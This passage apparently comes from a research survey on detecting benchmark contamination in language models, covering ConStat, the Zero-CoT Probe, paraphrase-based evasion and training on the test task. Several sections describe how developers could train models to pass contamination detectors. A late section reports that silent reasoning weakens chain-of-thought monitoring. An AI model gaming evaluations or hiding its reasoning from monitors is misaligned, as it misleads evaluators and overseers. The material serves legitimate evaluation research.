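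### Whether a rewritten benchmark can replace the original

If rewriting removed the advantage of a contaminated model, testers could simply publish scores on the new version and would not need the curve $H$. The 20 rewriting methods that Sun and colleagues tested fall well short of this. Besides resistance, the share of questions on which contamination leaves the result unchanged, they measured *fidelity*, which shows whether the rewritten benchmark still tests the same thing. If $c_i$ is 1 when a clean model answers original question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the same for the rewritten question, then

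$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|c_i - r_i|.$$

They compare results question by question because an average can stay the same while individual results change. A model that gets only the first two of five questions right before a rewrite, and only the last two right afterwards, scores 40% both times, although its results changed on four questions.

The table gives some averages over ten models on MMLU, with resistance measured after heavy contamination.

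| Change to the benchmark | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms in the question | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| Rewording, added context, extra and reordered options | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions on recall of related facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.965 |

None of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning made all five benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination than their unchanged versions. Translating the questions into Chinese changed clean models' results on about a quarter of the MMLU questions but gave almost no protection.

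Low fidelity can mean that the rewriting broke the question. One method changed the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" by adding the condition that the voter lives in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another method turned a simple ARC-Challenge question about the products of a chemical reaction into a comparison between several reactions.

These results are a weaker objection to ConStat than to replacing the benchmark. A set of new questions can serve as ConStat's reference benchmark even if it is harder than the original, because $H$ corrects for the difference in difficulty. ConStat mainly requires a reference score that is barely affected by training on the original benchmark, and new questions come closer to meeting that requirement than reworded ones do.

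### Contaminated reference models

ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If training on the benchmark raised the suspect model's score and every reference model's score by 10 points, the curve would rise by 10 points too, and $\delta$ would be zero. When some of the reference models are contaminated, the test misses more contaminated models but flags fewer clean ones.

As a safeguard, Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others. They removed one suspicious model but kept two others that they thought were probably contaminated, to avoid raising the number of false alarms. This check can find a model that stands out from the others, but not contamination that they all share. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a detector based on a model's internal representations. Its control has the same problem, and the paper calls a clean reference group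 "the assumption under audit, applied one level up".

Dekoninck and colleagues reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. Xiao and Cheng's results partly support this. Across 47 public models, the ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on reworded questions and at 0.972 with the ranking on new ones. But relative scores don't show whether any of the models is good enough for a task. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method cannot detect contamination uniform across all models.

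A tester can avoid reference models by writing control questions that nobody has published. Opoku and Banahene give the suspected model each control question in three wordings to measure how much rewording alone changes its score. But the method needs many questions. In simulations with 200 GSM8K questions and 60 controls, their rule for claiming contamination detected a ten-point advantage only 5% of the time, compared with 58% for 800 questions and 200 controls. The method also compares only wordings, so it would miss training on paraphrases.

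### Reference questions that measure something else

The new questions may have faults of their own. Dekoninck and colleagues removed near-duplicates and questions that closely resembled an original, and for GSM8K they also dropped problems with fractional or rounded answers. Some of the remaining questions probably still had wrong reference answers, but the team argues that such errors affect all models equally, so the curve accounts for them.

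An advantage that only one model has is harder to correct for. The questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote are probably easier for it than for other models, which would raise its predicted score and hide contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore consider the test unreliable for the model that wrote the questions. The test could also be unreliable for models trained on a lot of GPT-4 Turbo's text.

Xiao and Cheng's rankings suggest that the new questions match some benchmarks better than others. The correlation between rankings on the original and new questions was 0.96 to 0.99 for three benchmarks, but 0.86 for HellaSwag. Contamination may vary more between models on HellaSwag, or its new questions may test a slightly different skill. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. *EvalSafetyGap* lists this as a general limit of ConStat, which needs a defensible reference and provides statistical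 rather than causal evidence.

The problem is worst when the comparison uses a different benchmark. Two small models in the reference group scored 36 and 16 points higher on GSM8K than their MathQA scores predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gaps, because GSM8K lets a model reason in writing before it answers, while their MathQA test required an immediate choice.

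Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied the same pair and found that models ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA. They then trained every model on each benchmark with reinforcement learning. The training used one question with its answer and, on the rest, rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Afterwards the two rankings were much more alike, which suggests that much of the original disagreement came from unequal familiarity with the tasks. It doesn't rule out contamination, though, because training every model on the test questions could also cancel the advantage of one that had already seen them.

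Developers can give a model this familiarity without using any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task. They do not consider it malpractice, although it distorts comparisons between models. Under ConStat, it would count as benchmark-specific contamination if the model's score did not also improve on the other benchmark.

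### Training on the whole question type

An adaptive evader knows the contamination test and trains the model to pass it. Training on paraphrases of the benchmark already defeats the comparison with reworded questions. To defeat the comparison with new questions, the evader can train on many more questions of the same type, which raises the reference score along with the original one. Suppose the model in ConStat's illustration still scored 72% on the original benchmark but scored 85% on the new questions, and the curve used that 85% to predict an original score of 70%. Its $\delta$ would fall from 35 points to 2.

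The control study did not include such an evader. Xiao and Cheng say that training on freshly generated variants is one way to evade their own version of the comparison. The heavily rewritten questions in the Evasive Augmentation Learning experiments had a similar effect by accident, because training on them improved performance on unseen questions about as much as on seen ones on three of four benchmarks.

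In *DICE*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with ordinary paraphrases. They trained Llama 2 7B on half of GSM8K, mixed with general data, and also tested it on five other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 4.4% | 5.6% | 27.2% |
| With original questions | 94.1% | 15.7% | 26.1% |
| With paraphrases | 29.7% | 30.4% | 24.7% |

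After training on paraphrases, the model did as well on the unseen half as on the seen half, so new questions that closely resembled GSM8K would probably have shown no gap. The other benchmarks would have shown one, because the model's average score on them fell slightly. Phi-2 behaved the same way. With a fifth as much benchmark material, however, paraphrases raised Phi-2's average on the other benchmarks by 5.7 points, nearly as much as its average gain of 7.6 points on GSM8K and a close variant.

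Part of the gain on GSM8K may have come from learning how to present an answer. Clean Phi-2 scored only about 5% on GSM8K here, compared with 25% in the Evasive Augmentation Learning experiments, so the test apparently missed much of the model's ability. Learning how to present an answer may also explain why the gain carried over so fully to the unseen half. By contrast, in ConStat's control study, the Llama 2 models trained on paraphrases scored 21 to 50 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen one.

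Dekoninck and colleagues argue that ConStat is difficult to evade because passing it requires improvements that generalise. But it tests generalisation only to the questions in the reference benchmark. If a developer trains a model on a whole question type, the model really does get better at those questions, and only a benchmark with different types of question can show that the improvement stops there. However, clean models also differ most in that comparison.

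Tu and colleagues tried to detect this kind of training with a classifier trained on the internal states of a clean and a contaminated version of Llama 2. The classifier told the two apart with an AUROC above 99%, even on GSM8K questions that were in neither version's training data. The tester needs the weights and must first train both versions from the same starting model. Because the two versions differed in their training data as a whole, the classifier may have learned to recognise a particular model rather than contamination in general.

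## Testing a model without its reasoning steps

A model that writes out its reasoning may get a benchmark question right because it worked out the answer or because it trained on the question, and the score doesn't show which. To tell these apart, Lan, Cao and colleagues proposed the Zero-CoT (chain of thought) Probe in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (May 2026). This detector makes a model give its final answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and checks whether it does suspiciously well.

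Lan and colleagues hypothesize that training on a question, in any wording, gives the model a shortcut from the question's meaning to its answer. A clean model lacks this shortcut and usually needs the intermediate steps. To test this, they supplied smaller and smaller portions of a worked solution and had the model finish from there. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen questions widened as they removed more of the solution, and was widest when none was left.

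### How the probe works

With a downloadable model, the tester starts the model's reply with a phrase that introduces the final answer, so the model can only fill in the answer. Closed models usually don't allow this, so the tester has to instruct them to reply with only the answer.

A good score without reasoning steps doesn't prove contamination, because some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing anything down. The tester needs to know how well the model does on equally hard questions it has never seen. Lan and colleagues write such questions by changing both the story and the numbers in each benchmark question.

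In one of their examples, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the question asks for the average number of pages per book. The answer is 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160. A paraphrase changes Jack to Maria and "books" to "tomes" but keeps the numbers, so the answer is still 160. In the reference version, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that has learned to connect this problem with 160 can answer the first two versions without calculating, but it has to calculate the answer to the third.

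The probe can detect training on paraphrases because the reference version uses new numbers. If that version kept the old numbers, the shortcut would work on it too and the gap would disappear, as it did when Xiao and Cheng compared original questions with reworded ones.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reference questions and was told to keep the solution method and the rough size of the numbers. A question entered the set only if two other models both accepted its answer. Five students reviewed 200 of the questions from GSM8K and MATH. They found 198 correct and judged 187 as hard as the original, nine harder and four easier.

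The tester can compare the two sets of questions on any of four measures. Accuracy is the share of immediate answers that are right. Consistency is the share that match the answer the same model gives after reasoning, so the tester doesn't need an answer key. The other two are the probability the model assigns to the correct answer's first token and the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Both are a kind of likelihood test, applied to the answer instead of the question's wording.

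### From a *p*-value to a confidence score

The probe first tests whether the model does better on the original questions than on the reference questions by more than chance would explain. For the two probability measures, Lan and colleagues use bootstrapping with 10,000 redraws. For accuracy and consistency, they use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the model succeeds on one version and fails on the other.

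They then convert the *p*-value into a Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if the benchmark is contaminated than if it is clean:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \quad \text{for } p \le 1/e, \qquad \text{BF} = 1 \quad \text{for } p > 1/e.$$

The final score, Contamination Confidence, is

$$C = \frac{\text{BF}}{\text{BF} + 1}.$$

For $p = 0.01$, $\ln p$ is −4.61, so the Bayes factor is 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.61), or about 8, and $C$ is about 0.89. The usual threshold for statistical significance, $p = 0.05$, gives a $C$ of only 0.71. When $p$ is above 0.37, $C$ is 0.5, its lowest possible value, which means the test found no evidence of contamination, however well the model did on the reference questions.

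A $C$ of 0.89 means that the probability of contamination is at most 89%. The formula gives the *largest* Bayes factor that a given *p*-value can support, and the true one may be much smaller. The score also assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. If the tester thought that only one benchmark in ten was contaminated, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, and a Bayes factor of 8 would raise the probability to at most 47%.

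Both the formula and the *p*-value also depend on the assumption that only contamination or chance can cause a gap. If the reference questions are slightly harder, a clean model will show a gap too, and with enough questions, $C$ will approach 1.

### Results on models with known training data

Lan and colleagues first tested two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had disclosed training them on the official training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Because the models had seen the original wording, the team imitated evasion in reverse, by testing them on paraphrased questions. The table gives the models' accuracy without reasoning steps.

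| Model | Benchmark | Reference questions | Paraphrased questions | $C$ for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 21.7% | 27.3% | 0.917 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 20.4% | 30.0% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 33.2% | 42.3% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 31.3% | 43.1% | 1.000 |

On the original wording, DeepSeek-Math scored 29.7% on GSM8K and 37.3% on MATH. Paraphrasing reduced the gap between these scores and its scores on the reference questions by 30% on GSM8K and 43% on MATH. Some of what the probe detects depends on wording, but most of it remains after paraphrasing.

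Other detectors' scores fell more on the same model. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, the test that compares a question with its rewrites gave 0.73 on the original wording and 0.19 on paraphrases, both below its threshold of 0.85. In a completion test, the team gave the model the first 40% of each question and sampled 16 continuations. The best continuation's overlap with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 for original questions and 0.27 for paraphrases. The team didn't compare the probe with ConStat, which also uses new questions and would have been a stronger comparison.

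The team used GSM1K as a clean control. Its problems are similar to GSM8K's but appeared after both models' training data ended. DeepSeek-Math scored 16.0% on the GSM1K questions and 18.3% on their reference versions, and Qwen2.5-Math scored 23.3% and 22.2%. For accuracy, $C$ was 0.5 for both models. This is good evidence that changing the numbers alone doesn't make arithmetic problems harder for these models.

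In a more realistic experiment, Lan and colleagues contaminated models themselves, training Qwen2.5-Math on half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and Qwen3-8B on half of a mixture of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions. Each question appeared in six paraphrases and never in its original wording. They used supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning.

On the seen halves, $C$ was close to 1 on all four measures. On the unseen halves, it was between 0.50 and 0.64. With 2,172 and 1,325 questions, even a modest difference in difficulty should have raised $C$ well above that range, so the unseen halves are a strong check on the reference questions. It is less clear how a tester should interpret a value such as 0.64, because Lan and colleagues set no threshold for calling a model contaminated. Without a threshold, the probe has no definite false alarm rate.

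The reinforcement learning in this experiment apparently used the contaminated questions again. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe would still work if contamination were followed by clean reinforcement learning, which weakened the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B also ran with its long chain-of-thought mode switched off, and nobody appears to have tried the probe on a contaminated model that normally reasons at length. As of early December 2026, no independent group seems to have published a test of the probe.

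### How many questions the tester needs

Lan and colleagues describe $C$ as a measure of both the likelihood and the severity of contamination, but their own data count against its use as a measure of severity. They ran the probe on smaller samples of Omni-MATH with the same contaminated Qwen2.5-Math model.

| Questions | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reference questions | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
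| 50 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.578 |
| 100 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 0.794 |
| 200 | 24.5% | 17.0% | 0.888 |
| 500 | 26.0% | 17.8% | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 1.000 |

If the gap stays at 10 points, increasing the number of questions from 50 to 1,000 raises $C$ from barely above its minimum to its maximum, because there is more evidence. The gap itself is a better measure of how badly a model is contaminated.

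The probability measures need fewer questions than consistency does. The one based on the first token gave a $C$ of 0.95 with 50 questions, while consistency gave 0.59 with 500 and 0.99 with 1,000. Testers of closed models often can't get token probabilities and would then need several hundred questions, far more than the 30 in an edition of AIME.

The experiments also tested the favourable case in which the model had seen every question in the contaminated half. If only a fifth of a benchmark had leaked, a gap of 10 points would shrink to about 2.

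### When reasoning hides contamination

To check that removing the reasoning was necessary, Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason normally about the GSM8K training questions. It scored 95.8% on the originals, 94.6% on the paraphrases and 96.2% on the reference questions. $C$ fell to 0.5 for accuracy and was at most 0.645 on any measure they reported. They conclude that reasoning masks memorisation.

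A simpler description is that the model had no room to do better. It can solve nearly all of these problems with reasoning, so having seen them adds nothing to its score. Weaker models can gain from contamination even when they reason. ConStat let contaminated versions of Llama 2 and Phi-2 reason in writing and still found large gaps on GSM8K. In the Omni-MATH experiment, too, contamination raised the model's score on the seen half and left the unseen half about level. Removing the reasoning is thus most useful for a model that could solve the benchmark without having seen the questions. Contamination barely inflates such a model's score, and the probe mainly shows that the model trained on the questions.

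Lan and colleagues also used the near-identical scores with reasoning as evidence that the reference questions are as hard as the originals. This evidence is weak because scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty. Two problems may also be equally hard with reasoning but not without it, if one has more awkward numbers. GSM1K and the unseen halves are better checks because they compare difficulty without reasoning, but a tester would need a similar check for each new benchmark.

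### An evader who knows about the probe

A developer who knows that testers will change the numbers could train on renumbered questions as well as paraphrases. Lan and colleagues tried this by training Qwen3-8B on three paraphrases and three renumbered versions of each question in part of the mixed-subject benchmark.

| Measure | Reference questions | Original questions | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.6% | 39.2% | 0.987 |
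| Consistency | 29.8% | 37.1% | 0.862 |
| Probability of first token | 0.447 | 0.532 | 0.954 |
| Mean probability of all tokens | 0.319 | 0.418 | above 0.998 |

The probe still worked, but the result comes from one model and one mixture of training data. Half of the training versions kept the original numbers, so the model was still trained on the original answers. The result doesn't show whether the probe would work with a different balance, or with many more renumbered versions of each question.

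Lan and colleagues also argue that, because they don't publish the reference questions, evasion is nearly impossible in principle. Their example is evaluating $(a^3 + 4b^4)/8$ for $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, which is 16. The tester's version might be $(x^4 + 2y^2)/6$ for $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, which is 11. A developer can't practically train on every combination of numbers and is very unlikely to pick the tester's by chance.

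But as with ConStat, a developer might raise both scores together by training on enough variants of the questions, without having to guess the tester's numbers. Lan and colleagues reply that such a model has learned the problem. They would call the training ordinary data augmentation, the resulting score genuine, and the probe's clean result correct.

This reply is limited in the same way as the similar argument for ConStat, but more severely, because the reference questions here follow the benchmark's own problems step by step. A developer who trained on renumbered versions of all of GSM8K might pass the probe and still fail ConStat's comparison with freshly written problems.

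Keeping the questions secret also has drawbacks. Lan and colleagues published the method and the instructions for generating reference questions, but an accused developer can't check the questions used to support the accusation. Testing a closed model also requires sending the questions to the company that runs it.

### Questions without numbers

The probe works only on questions whose answers change when their numbers change. That covers mathematics and much of physics, chemistry and finance. A question about a court ruling or a historical event has no numbers to change, and a new question about a different event may be easier or harder than the original.

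Removing the reasoning is also less useful on questions that a clean model can answer immediately, because a correct immediate answer is then no sign of a shortcut. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without written reasoning. On GSM8K, it scored 91.1% with reasoning and 23.1% without, so a model that had memorised the answers could score noticeably higher without reasoning than a clean one. The scores were much closer on MMLU, at 78.7% with reasoning and 74.1% without, and on ARC-Challenge they were both 90.5%.

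### Models that won't stop reasoning

The probe also depends on the model skipping its reasoning. Lan and colleagues checked this on two closed OpenAI models. On GSM8K, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave only an answer every time. On 500 questions from MATH, GPT-4o did so for 94.2% of the originals and 92.8% of the reference questions, and GPT-5.1 for about 99% of each. Because GPT-4o reasoned slightly more often on the reference questions, its score on them would rise slightly more, which would make contamination harder to detect.

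Other models often write out reasoning even when instructed not to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models under various instructions not to reason. Even with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answers without reasoning on these questions from near zero to about 40%. The problem was smaller on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but most of the probe's results come from open-ended ones.

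With downloadable models, testers can get round this by writing the start of the reply themselves. Some closed models may not allow reasoning to be switched off. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users disable its built-in reasoning, so the researchers had to use the lowest setting. Such a model may reason without the tester seeing it, then give a bare answer. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may stop working as companies train models to reason step by step.

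### Models that can reason without writing

A model may also work through a problem without writing out its reasoning. The reference questions are meant to account for this, since a model that can do the arithmetic internally should do it equally well on both versions. But the more questions a model can solve this way, the fewer remain where memory makes a difference.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model can silently solve a share $s$ of the questions and has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the rest. It scores $s$ on the reference questions and $s + (1-s)m$ on the originals, so the gap is

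$$(1 - s)\,m.$$

For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, $s$ was 31.3% and the score on the originals was 49.3%, which gives an $m$ of about 26%. If the same model could solve 90% of the questions without reasoning steps, the gap between the two figures would fall from 18 points to 2.6, and the tester would need many more questions to detect it.

Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning. DeepSeek-Math answered 22% of the GSM8K reference questions this way, and GPT-5.1 answered 54%, though the two figures come from different parts of GSM8K. The UK AI Security Institute has since measured a much larger jump on harder problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in those tests solved problems that would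 take such a student about six minutes.

The institute studies silent reasoning because it makes AI agents harder to supervise. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some properties that supervision depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to better pretraining and to some changes in model design, so silent reasoning will probably keep improving. GSM8K may already be too easy for the probe to reveal much about the strongest models. The probe could still work on problems that those models can't solve silently, if someone can write equally hard reference versions.

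## Whether the gains are memorisation or learning

A developer could pass ConStat or the Zero-CoT Probe by training a model on many questions of the benchmark's type, but Dekoninck et al. and *The Illusion of Reasoning* both argue that the model would then have learned something real.

1. A test that compares scores flags any model whose benchmark score does not carry over to similar questions.
2. To pass, a developer must raise the model's score on similar questions that the tester keeps hidden.
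3. A model that does better on hidden questions has learned the task.
4. Evasion that works is therefore not cheating.

If this argument is sound, detection must eventually succeed, however well developers hide the test questions. Memorised answers alone can't help with questions that have different answers. But a model may learn to answer questions like those in the benchmark without getting better at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. The argument also assumes that a tester can detect any gap between the two scores, and small gaps are hard to tell from chance.

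### How far the gains reach

To measure how far such gains extend, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the questions or semantic duplicates they had generated. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. They call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to the related benchmark.

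The table gives accuracy in per cent. The related benchmarks are TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, least similar | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
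| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR questions are murder mysteries with two suspects. A program generated each one by building a tree of facts, such as motives and opportunities, and having a language model turn the tree into a story. The closest duplicates were new stories written from the same tree, while the least similar ones also changed the facts about the innocent suspect. Training on either kind, or on exact copies, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. The model can't have gained much from remembering particular stories, or the seen half would have improved more. It probably learned how to tell the murderer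 from the innocent suspect in this kind of story.

Accuracy hardly changed when the team trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's training data that most resembled the mysteries but were not duplicates, so similarity of topic was not enough to produce the gain. Some of the gain may still come from the worked solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Solutions from a better teacher model raised scores further, so the model may have been learning Claude's way of reasoning about such stories as well as the stories.

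The evidence that the gain stopped at MuSR is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that can barely do a task may show no improvement on it even if its reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control, because it asks about science, whereas ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend control benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

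On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrased puzzles raised accuracy by 2 points on the seen half and slightly lowered it on the unseen half. Training on puzzles that were paraphrased and also had their clues reordered and their categories replaced (colours with shapes, for example) lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. The team suspects that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the original test. A developer who disguised these puzzles would have gained little or nothing. However, the result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, including many of the "unseen" puzzles.

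The gains from semantic duplicates of MBPP questions extended beyond the seen half of the benchmark. Accuracy rose by 9 points on the seen half, 7 on the unseen half and 12 on HumanEval. It would be odd for leaked MBPP questions to help more with another benchmark than with MBPP itself. The duplicates came with newly written solutions that explained nearly every line of code in a comment, and these may have made the model a better programmer. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 12-point gain is only about twice its standard error. Exact copies helped mainly on the seen half, adding 17 points there, 2 on the unseen half and none on HumanEval.

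### Contamination at a realistic rate

These models trained on little besides benchmark material, which real developers are unlikely to do. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. For each MBPP test question, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts.

They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The contaminated models trained on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries. The clean models trained only on ordinary examples. The table shows the contaminated models' lead at the end of training, in percentage points.

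| Model | Lead on seen half | Lead on unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

All three leads on the unseen half were statistically significant, but more than half of Olmo 3's lead came from its clean version getting worse. Its clean and contaminated versions did equally well on unseen questions halfway through training, but the clean version then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The results for the Qwen models are more convincing because their clean versions improved during training and the contaminated ones still finished 10 to 11 points ahead.

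The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose exercises are common, but perhaps not for other benchmarks. In the MuSR experiment, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. Unusual questions would rarely make up that much of the training data by accident, though a developer could add that many on purpose.

### Why unseen questions sometimes gain little

In other experiments, models improved much more on the seen questions than on the unseen ones. The table compares some of the results above with those that Dekoninck and colleagues obtained by training Phi-2 on paraphrases. The gains are in percentage points.

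| Model and benchmark | Training data | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, MuSR | Semantic duplicates, least similar | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| Olmo 3, MBPP | Exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| Phi-2, GSM8K | Paraphrases, one copy | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Phi-2, GSM8K | Paraphrases, five copies | 20.7 | 11.3 |
| Phi-2, MMLU (part) | Paraphrases, five copies | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | Paraphrases, five copies | 16.5 | 1.4 |

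Whether training on test questions helps a model with unseen ones seems to depend on the kind of question. The murder mysteries are all built the same way, so a model that learns to solve some can solve others. MMLU questions have much less in common, and knowing one fact about law rarely helps answer the next question. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest this is why training on even the original MMLU questions hardly helped Phi-2 with the unseen ones.

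Training on one copy of the GSM8K paraphrases raised Phi-2's score by 11 points on both the seen and unseen halves. Four more copies added another 9 points on the seen half and almost nothing on the unseen half. The model apparently first learned how to handle this type of question, then began to memorise particular ones.

Models may also forget test questions as training continues. *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?* reports experiments on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, in which some test questions occurred up to 144 times in the pretraining data. The benefit disappeared when the models trained on more than five times the amount of text considered efficient for their size, as many modern models do. The paper also calculates that by the end of its training, Llama 3 had forgotten the data from the beginning. Forgetting should reduce the effect of accidental leaks early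 in pretraining, but not of test questions that a developer adds at the end.

A small difference between seen and unseen questions can mean that the model learned almost nothing from the test questions, or that it learned something that helps with all of them. In the MuSR experiments at a realistic rate, comparing the seen and unseen halves would have shown an effect of 3 to 6 points, although scores on the seen half were inflated by 13 to 17 points. When the training consisted almost entirely of murder mysteries, the measured effect would have been about zero.

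The same problem affects how researchers check their detectors. ConStat's control study measured the "true effect" as the gap between the seen and unseen halves, which leaves out any inflation the two halves share. ConStat's estimates agreed well with this measure, so they presumably leave out the shared inflation too. To measure it, a tester would need a clean version of the same model, which outsiders rarely have, or a related benchmark with questions of a different type.

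### Training on the test task

Training on the test task can bring much the same advantage without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term for any training that draws on knowledge of how testers will evaluate the model. For example, some developers add questions and answers to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

Researchers compared 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones,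 and the gap disappeared.

The newer models' advantage on MMLU was mostly in handling the format, which shows the model four lettered options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer text the model found most probable, the newer models had no significant lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use answer texts, the newer models had a significant lead only after the researchers reformatted the questions with lettered options. The lead is unlikely to come from memorised test questions, because it depended on the format while the questions stayed the same.

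The GSM8K result is less clear because fine-tuning on so many problems may well have made the older models better at arithmetic. If so, the newer models' lead was also a real difference in ability. The experiment shows that developers can produce this lead with a modest amount of the right training data, but it doesn't show that the newer models were no better at arithmetic.

New benchmarks don't solve this problem. In June 2024, the organisers of a public leaderboard for open models replaced its benchmarks, partly because of contamination. They considered two of the new ones, GPQA and MuSR, free of contamination, because access to GPQA was restricted and MuSR was recent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored higher on both, but that the lead vanished once all the models had been fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning reduced the lead less on two harder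 benchmarks, by 19% on MMLU-Pro (using multiple-choice questions) and by 33% on the hardest part of MATH (using mathematics problems). The fine-tuning data may have suited those benchmarks less well, or the newer models may really have been better at them.

### Whether successful evasion is cheating

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. They propose giving every model the same preparation before a test instead of trying to detect which models have been trained on the task. This requires a lot of suitable training data and access to fine-tune each model, which outsiders don't always have.

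Some researchers go further and argue that developers should bring every common task into the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to their own work, because how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks may not matter much if it has practised nearly everything users ask of it. They reply that developers should then say openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between practised examples, even when done well, is as useful as coping with something new.

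Whether successful evasion counts as cheating depends on whether the objection is to breaking a rule or to publishing a misleading score. A developer who trains on paraphrased test questions has broken a rule even if the model learns from them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues apply the same rule, accepting training on the task but not on the test data. Comparing scores can't show whether a developer followed that rule. On MuSR, training on exact copies gave nearly the same score as training on rewritten stories, and training on new stories from the same program might well have done so too.

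The score misleads only people who think it shows more than the model has learned. Someone who wants a model to solve school arithmetic problems is no worse off if the developer trained it on thousands of them. But a reader who treats a MuSR score as a measure of reasoning about long stories may be badly misled if the model has learned how one program constructs the test's mysteries. Passing a comparison test shows that the model has learned to answer the tester's type of question, so the argument for successful evasion holds only for uses that resemble those questions.

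### The smallest gap a tester can detect

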